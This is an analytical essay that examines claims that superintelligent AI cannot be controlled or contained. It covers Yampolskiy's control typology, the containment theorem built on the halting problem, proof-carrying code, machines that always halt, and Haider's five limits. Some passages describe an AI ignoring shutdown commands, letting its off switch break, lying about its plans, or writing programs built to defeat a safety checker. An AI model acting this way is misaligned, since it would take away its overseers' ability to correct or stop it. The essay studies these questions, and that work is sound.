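If a manager can lose at most 1% of an investor's money a week, and she gets statements every four weeks and needs two weeks to withdraw, he can lose about 6% before she gets her money out. If he can lose everything in one afternoon, she has the same legal right to dismiss him but hardly any control. The surgical patient is in a worse position because some cuts cannot be undone, however quickly anyone objects. A single label such as "delegated" covers all these cases, even though the amount of control differs.

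Yampolskiy considers one way of sharing control, a human-machine hybrid. He expects that the human brain would become a bottleneck as the machine improved, and that the machine part would end up making the decisions alone. He also mentions a scale by Hossain and Yeasin with six roles for a machine: carrying out commands, carrying out intentions, helping when needed, suggesting a course of action, leading people's activity, and replacing people. He says that his conclusions apply to this scale too, but does not go through the roles. The fourth role is awkward for his argument because it is what an adviser in the ordinary sense does. An adviser that only makes suggestions cannot force its values on anyone unless people do whatever it suggests.

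### When people can no longer take the power back

Yampolskiy expects that they will. He makes this reply mostly through authors he quotes, among them Ted Kaczynski, who murdered three people and injured 23 to publicize his anti-technology manifesto. Kaczynski thought people would leave one decision after another to machines because the machines decided better, until people could no longer run society themselves and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He did not predict that machines would seize power or that people would knowingly give it up. Another author in Yampolskiy's collection thinks that human governments may continue as ceremonial figureheads, like many monarchs. British monarchs, for example, still have to assent to every act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708.

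Delegating power raises two worries. The first is that taking it back becomes too difficult. The fund's owner may find that nobody else will manage her money, or that selling everything would cost her half of it. The second is that she can no longer tell whether she should take it back. If she can't understand her statements, she has no reason to dismiss a manager who is ruining her. Yampolskiy quotes a related warning about "intellectual debt", which builds up as people rely on answers they don't understand.

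The second worry is less serious where people can judge results without understanding methods. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can usually tell whether her knee still hurts. But this doesn't work for harm that appears decades later or that only the adviser can notice, and a superintelligence might make many decisions that risk such harm. The reply is therefore strong against the view that a right to revoke is enough by itself.

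This argument does not support the premise that control is exclusive, though. If people gradually lose the power to take decisions back, they must still have had it after they delegated. Whether they lose it also depends on things they can influence, such as whether they keep alternatives running and how many decisions they hand over at once. Kaczynski and the others predict what societies will do under pressure. The prediction may be a good one, but it does not provide the proof Yampolskiy announced that safety and control cannot go together.

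Yampolskiy also weakens the link between control and safety when he writes in his own paper that loss of control to AI does not necessarily mean existential risk, only that "we are not in charge". Someone might accept not being in charge. To show that such a person would also be unsafe, Yampolskiy has to return to step 2, the claim that the AI's values would differ from ours.

### The two kinds in the middle

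Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control. He calls them "just intermediates" between explicit and delegated control, and says that each trades some control for some safety without guaranteeing either. In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy have a category for theorems about trade-offs, which includes Arrow's theorem on voting and a result about fairness, but they put the uncontrollability of AI in the deduction category, with the other results that come from self-reference.

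It doesn't follow from a fault at both ends of a range that the middle has it too. Bathwater can be freezing at one end of the tap and scalding at the other, and there is a comfortable bath in between. To rule out the middle, Yampolskiy would have to show that no design *d* is both fully safe and fully under control:

¬∃d (Safe(d) ∧ Controlled(d))

His arguments about explicit and delegated control would give him this for two values of *d*, even if both arguments succeeded.

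Yampolskiy's account of delegated control is also hard to reconcile with a trade-off between control and safety, in which giving up some of one should bring more of the other. He says that delegated control provides "no control at all" and is also "a safety nightmare". If he is right, people who move all the way from explicit to delegated control give up their control and gain no safety. The stronger his argument against delegated control is, the less sense it makes to describe the kinds in between as trading control for safety.

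The self-driving car example suggests that the trade-off exists in some situations but not in others. Suppose the passenger says "stop" because she needs a toilet. A car under implicit control pulls over at the shoulder, which is safer than stopping in the middle of the highway and closer to what she wanted. But suppose she says "stop" because she has seen a child in the road that the sensors missed. The same car overrides her by looking for a good place to pull over, when she would have been much better off with one that stopped immediately. Designers can reduce this conflict, for instance by giving the passenger an emergency brake, but how much they can reduce it is an engineering question.

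Yampolskiy illustrates his general claim with curves in which human control falls as an AI's capability and autonomy rise. He cites no data for the curves in the text or caption, so they are best read as a statement of his thesis, not evidence for it. He adds that "increased autonomy is synonymous with decreased safety", which makes the link between autonomy and safety true by definition. Modern lifts automatically close their doors and stop level with the floor, which attendants once did by hand, and passengers are no less safe. Lifts tell us little about superintelligence, but the example is relevant because the curves are supposed to describe how capability and control are related in general.

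With autonomy defined in this way, control and safety both fall as capability rises, so the trade-off would be between capability on one side and control and safety on the other. Yampolskiy comes close to saying this when he writes that people could find a point where they "sacrifice some capability in return for some control", and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only a limited degree of risk. Many of his opponents would be happy with that outcome, but it is hard to reconcile with his premise that there is no partial safety where existential risks are concerned.

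### What aligned control takes for granted

Aligned control has the opposite problem from delegated control, because its definition makes it sound too good. In the example of the car, the AI "understands" that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet. One cannot understand something that is false, so if the definition requires understanding, a car that guesses wrong was never under aligned control, and aligned control can never fail. If the definition requires only a guess, then cars under aligned control can exist, but some will take a passenger who is having a heart attack to a rest stop. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about his own proposal, noting that someone could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the movements of its leaves.

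It is also unclear what the AI has to get right. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things that an AI might be aligned with, and Yampolskiy cites five of them. All five can differ for a single passenger in a car. Suppose she says "Stop the car, I feel sick", has driven past the gym every evening for a year, and has a heart condition that she doesn't know about.

- A car aligned with her instructions stops at once.
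- A car aligned with her expressed intentions stops where she can get out safely.
- A car aligned with her revealed preferences goes by what she has done before, and certainly does not stop at the gym.
- A car aligned with her informed preferences drives to a hospital, as she would ask it to if she knew about her heart.
- A car aligned with her well-being also drives to the hospital, and may start taking her to the gym once she has recovered, whether or not she would ever want that.

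The first car is under explicit control and the last is close to delegated control. Any of the three in between could be said to do what the passenger wants. Fred's diamond is a case of informed preferences, and so is much of coherent extrapolated volition. Yampolskiy reports that Gabriel found unsafe and undesirable outcomes under each of these interpretations. That is a reason to choose carefully between them, and perhaps to combine them, but occasional bad results fall far short of showing that a method is impossible.

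A more promising basis for a proof is the entry in Brcic and Yampolskiy's table on limits to deducing people's preferences, which they mark as proven. They class it with indistinguishability results, which apply where different causes produce the same data, so an observer can't identify the cause however much data they collect. The passenger who never goes to the gym may dislike exercise, or she may want to go but lack the willpower, and her evening drives look the same either way. An AI that learned only from her behaviour would have to assume something about how well she acts on her wishes. This limits aligned control with certainty, but it doesn't establish how often reasonable assumptions would lead the AI to the right answer.

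An AI that served a person without error would still be only as safe as that person. Yampolskiy presents this as a dilemma: because humans are a danger to themselves and others, an AI under human control may do unsafe things, but an AI that prevents this takes control away from people. Human control does allow unsafe actions, but so does a driver's control of a car without a computer. Laws and brakes restrict what drivers can do with their cars, and nobody concludes that drivers have no control over them.

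### Meaningful human control

The debate about autonomous weapons has produced a definition of control that does not depend on who is giving orders. Campaigners and governments widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one, adapted from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

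- **Tracking:** the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome of the system's operations back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think a human operator is enough to put a system under human control. They mention a weapon operator whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on. He is "in the loop", and the weapon may not fire without him, but he has too little information to decide anything. Even an operator who makes a real contribution to what happens lacks control if he can't appreciate what the system is capable of. They also recall a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a car in autonomous mode. He was in the driving seat, but the car mistook a large white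 truck for a piece of the sky and so failed to respond to the most important thing on the road.

Conversely, a system can meet both conditions while acting without orders. If the fund manager learns that one of his companies has bought a cigarette factory and sells its shares before the owner hears the news, he is responding to her reasons. The same could be true of a machine in his place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that higher levels of autonomy "can and should be combined with human control and responsibility", which directly contradicts Yampolskiy's curves. They also reject the idea that delegating decisions to a machine always removes human responsibility.

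Their account still gives some support to Yampolskiy's side. Like aligned control, the tracking condition describes a success without explaining how to achieve it, and a system that follows the reasons of the people who deploy it is only as good as those reasons. The tracing condition may be even harder to meet. If a person needs to appreciate what a system can really do in order to have meaningful control over it, nobody would have such control over a machine that no human understood, even if it served everybody well. By this definition, a car that picks its own route can be under human control, but a superintelligence would be under human control only if some people understood it well enough to answer for what it did.

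## Containment as a decision made in advance about every program

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, people control an AI by deciding whether to let it act, not by giving it orders. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always get this decision right before the AI runs. Their critics accept the short proof but dispute whether keeping people safe from an AI requires such an algorithm, which depends on the definition of containment.

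### The definition and the proof

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if "there is a control strategy that prevents its acting on the external world" whenever "there is a reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans", and that "allows it otherwise". They then divide the work between two functions:

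- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D harms humans, and FALSE if it doesn't.
- Control(R, D) computes Harm(R, D), disables R if the answer is TRUE, and lets it run if the answer is FALSE.

Harm is an advance decision procedure, an algorithm that always finishes and says correctly, before a program runs, whether the program will do harm.

The proof that Harm cannot exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes as input any program T and an input I for T. HaltHarm runs T on I and, if that run ends, executes HarmHumans(), a command that harms humans. Running T alone harms nobody, because T has no connection to the outside world. So HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, and anyone who had Harm could solve the halting problem by computing Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)). No algorithm solves the halting problem, so Harm does not exist.

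The proof would also work if HarmHumans() were replaced with a command that prints "hello". It would then show that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever print "hello". Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation: if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies this result to the question of whether a business's AI agent will stay within its refund limit.

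### Three conditions in one definition

The first condition is that one procedure must work for all programs. Harm takes R as an input, so whoever writes Harm must make it handle every R that anyone might write, including programs written only to defeat it.

Second, Control computes Harm before R runs, and only then allows or disables R. The definition doesn't quite require this order, since it calls only for a strategy that keeps R from acting on the world. A mechanism that monitored HaltHarm as it ran could block the command HarmHumans() when it came, without having predicted it.

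The third is the permission clause, "allows it otherwise", which requires a control strategy to let every harmless program run, even one that looks strange or is hard to recognize as harmless.

The definition also doesn't match the algorithm. The definition depends on whether there is "a reason to predict" harm, while Harm has to return the truth, and people can lack a reason to predict something that will happen. Pérez-Acle (2026) builds on HaltHarm in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* and gives a good example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and does something forbidden if it finds one. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, and most mathematicians expect that there is none. So nobody has much reason to predict harm, and under the definition as written we should let the program run. Control, however, may let it run only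 if the conjecture is true, which nobody knows.

Suppose engineers decide what counts as a reason, such as an alarm from a particular analysis program within an hour. A strategy that blocks R if the alarm goes off and allows it otherwise then satisfies the written definition for every program, and the theorem does not apply to it. But the strategy would also let through any harm the analysis missed. Alfonseca and colleagues clearly want more, because they introduce the two functions by assuming control strategies that guarantee no human comes to harm. The algorithm therefore matches their intention better than the definition does, although the definition is closer to what people usually expect of a precaution.

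### Blocking everything

Without the permission clause, containment is easy, because a procedure that blocks every program meets the other two conditions. Such a procedure is useless, since it would prevent anyone from using the superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues make this point about isolating an AI completely, which they say would mean forgoing its enormous potential benefits.

So the clause is there for a good reason, but it requires much more than usefulness. A procedure that approved a million valuable programs and blocked one harmless program that nobody wanted would still violate it.

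### Allowing "don't know"

Some procedures fall between blocking every program and judging every program perfectly. They approve a program only if they can establish that it is harmless. Otherwise they return "don't know", and the program stays off. Suppose people submit 1,000 programs, 950 harmless and 50 harmful. A cautious checker approves 700 of the harmless ones and none of the harmful ones.

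| Procedure | Harmless programs it approves | Harmful programs it approves | Does it contain the 1,000 programs, by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 950 | 50 | No |
| Block everything | 0 | 0 | No |
| Cautious checker | 700 | 0 | No |
| Perfect judgement | 950 | 0 | Yes |

The cautious checker fails the definition because it blocks 250 harmless programs, even though nobody is harmed. If every refusal counted as a verdict of "harmful", the checker would give 750 correct verdicts, fewer than the 950 from approving everything. Whether 700 approvals are enough depends on which programs they are. They might not be enough if all 700 were versions of tic-tac-toe and the 250 blocked programs included the only cure for some disease.

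The theorem rules out perfect judgement for all programs, but not for these 1,000, since a list of 1,000 correct answers would provide it if somebody knew them. *Intent-Driven Computing* states that no analysis of what arbitrary programs do can be sound, complete and decidable at once. A sound checker never approves a harmful program, a complete one approves every harmless program, and a decidable one always finishes. The cautious checker isn't complete, because it rejects some harmless programs.

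Pérez-Acle shows that every sound checker fails to approve some harmless program. Given any such checker, he constructs a program that looks for the checker's approval of that same program and does harm only if it finds it. If the checker approved the program, the program would do harm, and the checker would not be sound. So the checker does not approve the program, and the program is harmless because it never finds the approval. The program is not much longer than the checker, so the failure doesn't depend on very long programs.

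He also measures how many safe programs simple checkers reject. One checker rejects every program that contains the forbidden command, even if the program could never reach it. Among the miniature systems he examined, it approved 71.9% of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3% of the safe ones with five. More careful methods did better. On 483,641 very short programs, they correctly judged the safety of 98.2% and left the rest undecided. These are toy programs, and the percentages are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but engineers already use checkers of this kind. Linux's eBPF verifier, for example, admits an extension to the core of the operating system only if it can prove the extension safe.

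Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the containment paper, explained the theorem differently in a Max Planck Society press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. He said that a containment algorithm might get stuck and that nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which makes the algorithm unusable. But if the algorithm has to give its verdict before the AI runs, the AI stays off while the algorithm is working. People can also set a deadline and treat no answer by then as "don't know". This gives them a cautious checker that is usable for every program it approves in time.

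### A limit on the number of steps

Suppose we ask only whether R will do harm within its first T steps, where T might be a trillion. This question is decidable for all programs, because we can simulate R for T steps in isolation and see whether it reaches HarmHumans().

Alfonseca and colleagues overstate the case when they say that any solution to the harming problem must simulate R, because a checker can often establish from a program's text that it is harmless, for instance if its only command is to print a greeting. But Pérez-Acle proves that something close to their claim holds in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes well before step T, the program still has time to do this. A checker that is right about every program must therefore spend about T steps on this one, so it can't be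 much faster than the simulation. When Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers on programs of this kind, with limits between 8 and 1,024 steps, all but the one that simulated all T steps were wrong every time, including one that simulated half of them.

This result also applies to real computers, which have finite memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it has done no harm after 2ᵐ steps, it has been in some state twice, so it is looping and will never do harm. The harming problem is therefore decidable in principle for every computer anyone will ever build, provided that D is complete at the start. But with only 300 bits of memory, enough for about 37 letters, 2ᵐ is roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine making a billion billion steps a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to run that many steps.

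Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which 1.6% eventually performed the forbidden act. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of those that did. A 128-step test missed none at any program length. But nobody had designed these programs to delay the act, and a program could pass the 128-step test by delaying it until step 129.

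A limit therefore helps only if people also switch R off after T steps. Even then, R may have started something that continues without it, such as a payment scheduled for next week or an infection. Whether the checker counts this as harm depends on how its builders define harm, and in the proof, harm is a single command.

### One fixed program

We can also still require a correct and timely verdict, but only for a single program on a single input. Some algorithm then trivially gives the right answer, as with the Goldbach program, and the difficulty is knowing which one.

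Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard this can be with busy beavers. The busy beaver for n states is the Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape before it halts. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers for every n. They add that some algorithm can do so for any given n, but it has to become more complex as n grows. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. When the containment paper came out, people believed that about 40 other five-state machines would never halt, but they could not prove it. An online collaboration settled the last cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that Marxen and Buntrock had found the five-state busy beaver 35 years earlier.

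The paper argues that if people can hardly analyze machines with five states, inspecting a superintelligence must be harder still. That may well be true, but the five-state machines that took longest to analyze were, in effect, selected for being hard to understand. A large program written to be easy to check can take less work to inspect than a tiny one that behaves erratically.

### The reply from Cambridge

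A few weeks after the paper appeared in a journal, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepts the theorem, but its main objection is that engineers reason about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. According to CSER, writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and AI researchers almost never have to worry about whether their programs will halt.

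Alfonseca and colleagues address in their paper the objection that only one program, R, needs to be checked. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as input, and that D can be any such input. If so, having only one R to check helps little, because each input can contain a different program T, and checking R on all inputs can involve as many problems as checking every program.

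CSER replies that people could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. It also uses Turing's remark, which the paper quotes, that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. A person could follow any program's instructions, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and we don't call them unpredictable in principle.

There is a further gap in the assumption. To be *able* to run any program is not enough to make harm undecidable. Suppose a website lets visitors run any code they like on a sealed computer that can do nothing except display the result in grey letters. It is as universal as a machine can be, but no input will make it launch a missile. The proof itself relies on this, because it takes for granted that running T harms nobody. For the theorem to carry over to one fixed R, there must also be a way to turn every T and I into an input D such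 that

Harm(R, D) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I

HaltHarm meets this condition because it carries out the instruction "run T, then do harm". A superintelligence would also meet it if it carried out such instructions, but not if it reliably ignored them. Assuming that R's language contains the command HarmHumans() doesn't settle whether it would carry them out, because a program need not use every command in its language.

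A defender of the paper can say that a useful superintelligence would not be sealed like the website. To stop an epidemic, it would have to act on the results of its calculations, some of which may be long and unpredictable. This is a fair reply, and it makes it plausible that people could not predict such a machine. But it depends on a claim about how superintelligences will probably work, which the theorem doesn't prove. CSER concedes that an AI whose behaviour is predictable in principle may be far too complex for anyone to predict in practice, and considers this a great potential source of risk.

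In its coverage of the preprint, Motherboard similarly objected that people who can't predict an algorithm may still be able to make it behave properly from the start. Alfonseca was not so sure this would work for containment.

### Running only what comes with a proof

Some researchers agree with Alfonseca and colleagues that only certainty is enough, and conclude that people should restrict what they build. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they meet a specification. They take the idea from George Necula's work on "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s.

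The proposal relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding the right one can be extremely hard, but a complete checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write both the program and the proof, but never the checker. The AI's intelligence relative to its users then doesn't matter, because even a far more intelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem.

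Suppose a superintelligence submits HaltHarm with some T and I built in. It has to attach a proof that T never halts on I. If T does halt, no such proof exists, and the hardware blocks the program. If T never halts and the AI can prove it, the program is safe to run. If T never halts but nobody can prove it, the hardware blocks a harmless program. This violates the permission clause, so the hardware does not count as containment under the definition of Alfonseca and colleagues. Tegmark and Omohundro would accept this, since they think safety is worth considerable inconvenience and perhaps trillions of dollars.

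They also argue that a system without a proof of safety must have a flaw, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models has a proof, and to the fact that computers have only finitely many states. This is right in principle, because checking every state of a safe finite machine would prove that it is safe. But that proof may be too long for anybody to write down, so people's failure to produce one is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

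The greater difficulty is specifying what the proof should prove. Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also imagine machines that will not produce DNA without a proof that it is safe. Such a proof would have to start from a mathematical model of the human body, and would establish safety only in that model. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks that the relevance of any such proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised", though errors in the biological model would probably cause problems sooner.

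They also don't expect to prove much about large neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy. They would instead have AI extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. So the proposal shows only that the theorem doesn't rule out AIs that people could contain, not that any existing AI is one of them.

### Machines that always halt

HaltHarm is hard to judge only because T may run forever. If every T were sure to halt, HaltHarm would always do harm, and Harm could return TRUE for it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI so that every run ends after a finite number of steps. They would start from a few operations with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many AIs guaranteed to have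 them, although most possible programs are not among these AIs.

Many neural networks already halt, because they do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If the input has L bits, one can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and examine every output. For a 40-character message, the number of cases has 97 digits, so Melo and colleagues call the problem decidable but intractable. For models that always halt, they suggest a method that takes less computation, in which a second program checks each output and replaces any that fails the check with a harmless one, though that second program is hard to write.

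The guarantee is also easy to lose. A language model that runs in a loop until its output marks the task as finished may never halt. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of rounds, a limit they compare to mortality.

Melo and colleagues claim that once halting is certain, other properties become decidable too. This is true for finitely many inputs, because one can run the program on each and see what it does, but it is false for infinitely many. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and does harm if T has halted by then. It halts on every n, but it is harmless on every n exactly when T never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it is harmless. The problem does not arise in Melo and colleagues' example because the inputs of their network have a fixed length.

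They don't claim that a machine is good because it halts, and they note that the same method could produce an AI with a proof that it is misaligned. Their restriction makes the question answerable, but the answer may still be that the machine should not be run.

### "Cannot be contained"

In the journal version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues introduce the theorem by supposing that people already have a superintelligent AI perfectly contained, then ask whether experts could test it and establish that it is safe to release. On this reading, the theorem concerns the decision to release the AI, and people's inability to predict what it would do outside does not enable it to escape. The paper's title, however, suggests that a superintelligence would escape any containment, and the press release goes further, calling it "fundamentally impossible" to control one.

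Alfonseca and colleagues worded their claim more carefully in the journal version than in the preprint. The preprint's abstract calls "such containment" impossible. In the journal version, they added the word "total" and conceded a small error rate.

The theorem rules out only a procedure that decides in advance, for every program, whether it will do harm, and this limit does not depend on superintelligence. HaltHarm is two lines long and can run on a phone. Synced (2021) reported that Alfonseca also expects it to be impossible to fully control AIs of human intelligence. If the theorem were the only reason, the same conclusion would apply to a washing machine with a programmable chip. He and his co-authors note that people run billions of programs without any proof that opening an app won't launch nuclear missiles, and are confident for all practical purposes that it won't.

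They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, and there is a good reason to agree. Programs that defeat a checker are rare among random ones, as Pérez-Acle found, but a superintelligence could write them on purpose. This would be a serious danger if the checker approved whatever it couldn't fault. A sound checker would refuse such programs, so the AI could use them to make the checker less useful but not to get harm past it. To get harm past a sound checker, the AI would have to find a kind of harm that the people who wrote the checker had not thought to include.

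## Control as full prediction and as superior intelligence

Haider (2024), in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues that people can control a machine only if they can predict everything it does. Rudnick argues that they must be at least as intelligent as the machine. Haider deposited her paper as a preprint in the PhilSci Archive in November 2024. Rudnick's is marked "Final Draft" and dated November 2019. Neither paper names a journal that has published it.

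### Two requirements in one definition

Haider defines complete control over an AI as the ability to fully predict its actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. She cites Bostrom's book for this, although he doesn't mention prediction when he states the control problem.

If P stands for the first requirement and S for the second, complete control is P ∧ S, which fails if either part fails:

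¬P → ¬(P ∧ S)

A proof that nobody can fully predict a superintelligence would therefore show that complete control is impossible. But it would not show whether S, the part that keeps people alive, can be met. The two requirements are independent, since a time bomb with a visible clock is completely predictable but unsafe, and a wind-up toy in a playpen is safe even though nobody can predict where it will go next.

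Haider argues from five limits, which affect the two requirements very differently.

| Limit | Her main ground | Full prediction | Meeting safety requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | The order "Disobey this order" | Unaffected | Affected only if safety means obeying every order |
| Indeterminacy | Nobody can turn all of morality into rules | Unaffected | The requirements are hard to write |
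| Incorrigibility | An AI may resist being shut down | Unaffected | Affected, for the designs studied |
| Unverifiability | Löb's theorem | Unaffected | Some proofs of safety are unavailable |
| Incomputability | The halting problem | Impossible for programs in general | Affected only if safety needs a verdict in advance |

Haider's incompleteness limit is the "Disobey!" paradox, which she takes from Yampolskiy. A machine's response to a paradoxical order can be perfectly predictable, for example an error message. Haider says the paradox rules out explicit control, by which she means hard-coded commands, such as a rule that removes social media posts with certain keywords. She says her other four limits concern implicit control, by which she means influencing a machine indirectly, through its learning environment, rewards or evolutionary pressures. She cites Yampolskiy here, but he uses the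 two terms to describe how literally a machine takes an order.

Control that is explicit in Haider's sense can be implicit in Yampolskiy's, and vice versa. If engineers use rewards to train a car to brake the moment anyone says "stop", the car is under implicit control in Haider's sense and explicit control in Yampolskiy's. If they hard-code a rule to pull over at the next safe place, the car is under explicit control in Haider's sense and implicit control in Yampolskiy's. The difference matters because the paradox arises only with a machine that takes orders in language. Haider's example of explicit control is a keyword filter, which doesn't take such orders, so nobody can order it to disobey.

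Indeterminacy concerns what to require of an AI. Haider appeals to David Hume's point that no one can derive what they ought to do from facts alone, and to the anti-codifiability thesis that no set of rules captures morality completely. Her example is a self-driving car that must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and perhaps injure its passengers. A utilitarian might want it to swerve, while others might object to deliberately harming people who entrusted their safety to the car. But a car that always swerves is predictable and meets any requirement to swerve, so people only disagree about whether that is the right requirement. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the anti-codifiability thesis as an unproven conjecture. Some safety requirements, such as not releasing a deadly virus, don't need a complete theory of morality.

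### Shutdown and Löb's theorem

Incorrigibility is the limit that most directly concerns safety. An AI is corrigible if it accepts human interventions such as shutdown. Haider describes a simulation by Ryan Carey in which an AI meant to follow shutdown commands might ignore them if its reward function didn't give it enough reason to comply. She also discusses work by Soares and colleagues on making an AI indifferent to shutdown, so that it expects the same utility U whether people switch it off or leave it running. Such an AI has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the off switch. But if keeping the switch working lowers its utility by any amount c, it gets U − c with a working switch and U without one, so it lets the switch break.

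This is a serious problem, but it concerns particular designs. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite Carey's paper, among others, for the claim that people can't interrupt an intelligent agent, but they mark the claim as proven only under limited assumptions. Haider explains the problem by saying that intelligent agents with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps them achieve that goal. If she is right, people can predict something important about a superintelligence before anyone has built one, which counts against the claim that it is unpredictable.

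Unverifiability concerns proofs that an AI is safe. Haider imagines an AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only if it can prove that the consequences will be good, and which has to design a more powerful successor. She argues from Löb's theorem that it can't verify the successor. Let S now be a consistent system of axioms that can express arithmetic, and let □A mean that S proves A. The theorem is:

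If S proves □A → A, then S proves A.

In her appendix, A is the statement "This AI is safe". She says that an AI that verifies its own safety must prove □A → A, and that it would then prove A even if A were false. But she doesn't show that S would prove □A → A when A is false. If S proves only true statements, it can't prove a false A, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove □A → A either.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee. If S proved □A → A for every A, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So Deep Thought 1.0 can't approve its successor on the grounds that whatever the two of them can prove must be true. It may still be able to prove that a particular program never does a particular thing. People can also use stronger axioms than the machine does, but they then have to trust those axioms.

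The fifth limit, incomputability, is the theorem that no algorithm can determine in advance, for every program, whether that program will do harm. It is the only one of the five that directly rules out a kind of prediction. Whether it affects safety depends on whether people need that prediction to control a machine.

### A thermostat and a good regulator

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 can't predict when someone will open a window, but it keeps the room at about 20 degrees because it measures the temperature and reacts. If the heater were too weak for a very cold winter, the thermostat would fail, and a perfect weather forecast wouldn't help.

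There is still a respectable argument for tying control to prediction. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of that system. If so, whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be a model of it. However, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a broader theorem, but the model in it can be trivial, and an outside observer has to attribute it to the system. A thermostat could presumably be a model in this sense without representing windows.

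Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the original theorem applies only to the simplest *optimal* regulators, not to those that are merely good enough. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes a related result, the internal model principle, which in its classical form applies to linear systems whose properties don't change over time. Under this principle, a controller can perfectly cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a working copy of whatever generates them. For example, headphones can completely remove a steady hum only if something inside them oscillates at the same frequency, but a cheaper pair might make the hum much quieter without it.

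Haider could use this in her defence, since she defines *complete* control, and perfect control does require a model in these cases. But if people accept a little hum, a model is no longer required.

### Unknown moves and a known winner

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that full prediction of a superintelligence is impossible. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, she could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions. Yampolskiy reused the proof in his 2020 paper on control.

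The proof has a gap, because a person can make the same decisions as someone else without being as smart. A pupil who has seen the answer sheet can predict all her teacher's answers and write them down, and still be bad at mathematics. Similarly, if a superintelligence published its plans every evening and kept to them, anyone who read them would know what it would do the next day. It might lie about its plans, but the proof doesn't rely on that possibility. The argument does make it plausible that nobody could work out all of a superintelligence's decisions unaided.

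Control doesn't depend on this as much as one might expect. Yampolskiy's own examples include the chess computer Deep Blue and the game-playing program AlphaZero. Their developers didn't know which move the program would make at each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it did. Suppose someone predicts each of a program's moves with 90% accuracy, independently of the others. In a game in which it makes 40 moves, the probability that she gets them all right is

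0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

She can still be almost certain who will win.

The developers could control the program without having to predict its moves. They chose its goal and could switch it off in the middle of a game. Its opponent could predict the result as confidently as they could, but this gave him no control over the program. Prediction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

The developers could also verify some of the program's behaviour. Haider quotes Gerwin Klein, who works on the mathematical verification of software, as saying that if a system can have "truly unexpected behaviour", then "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". But programmers can prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move, even if its play surprises everyone who watches it.

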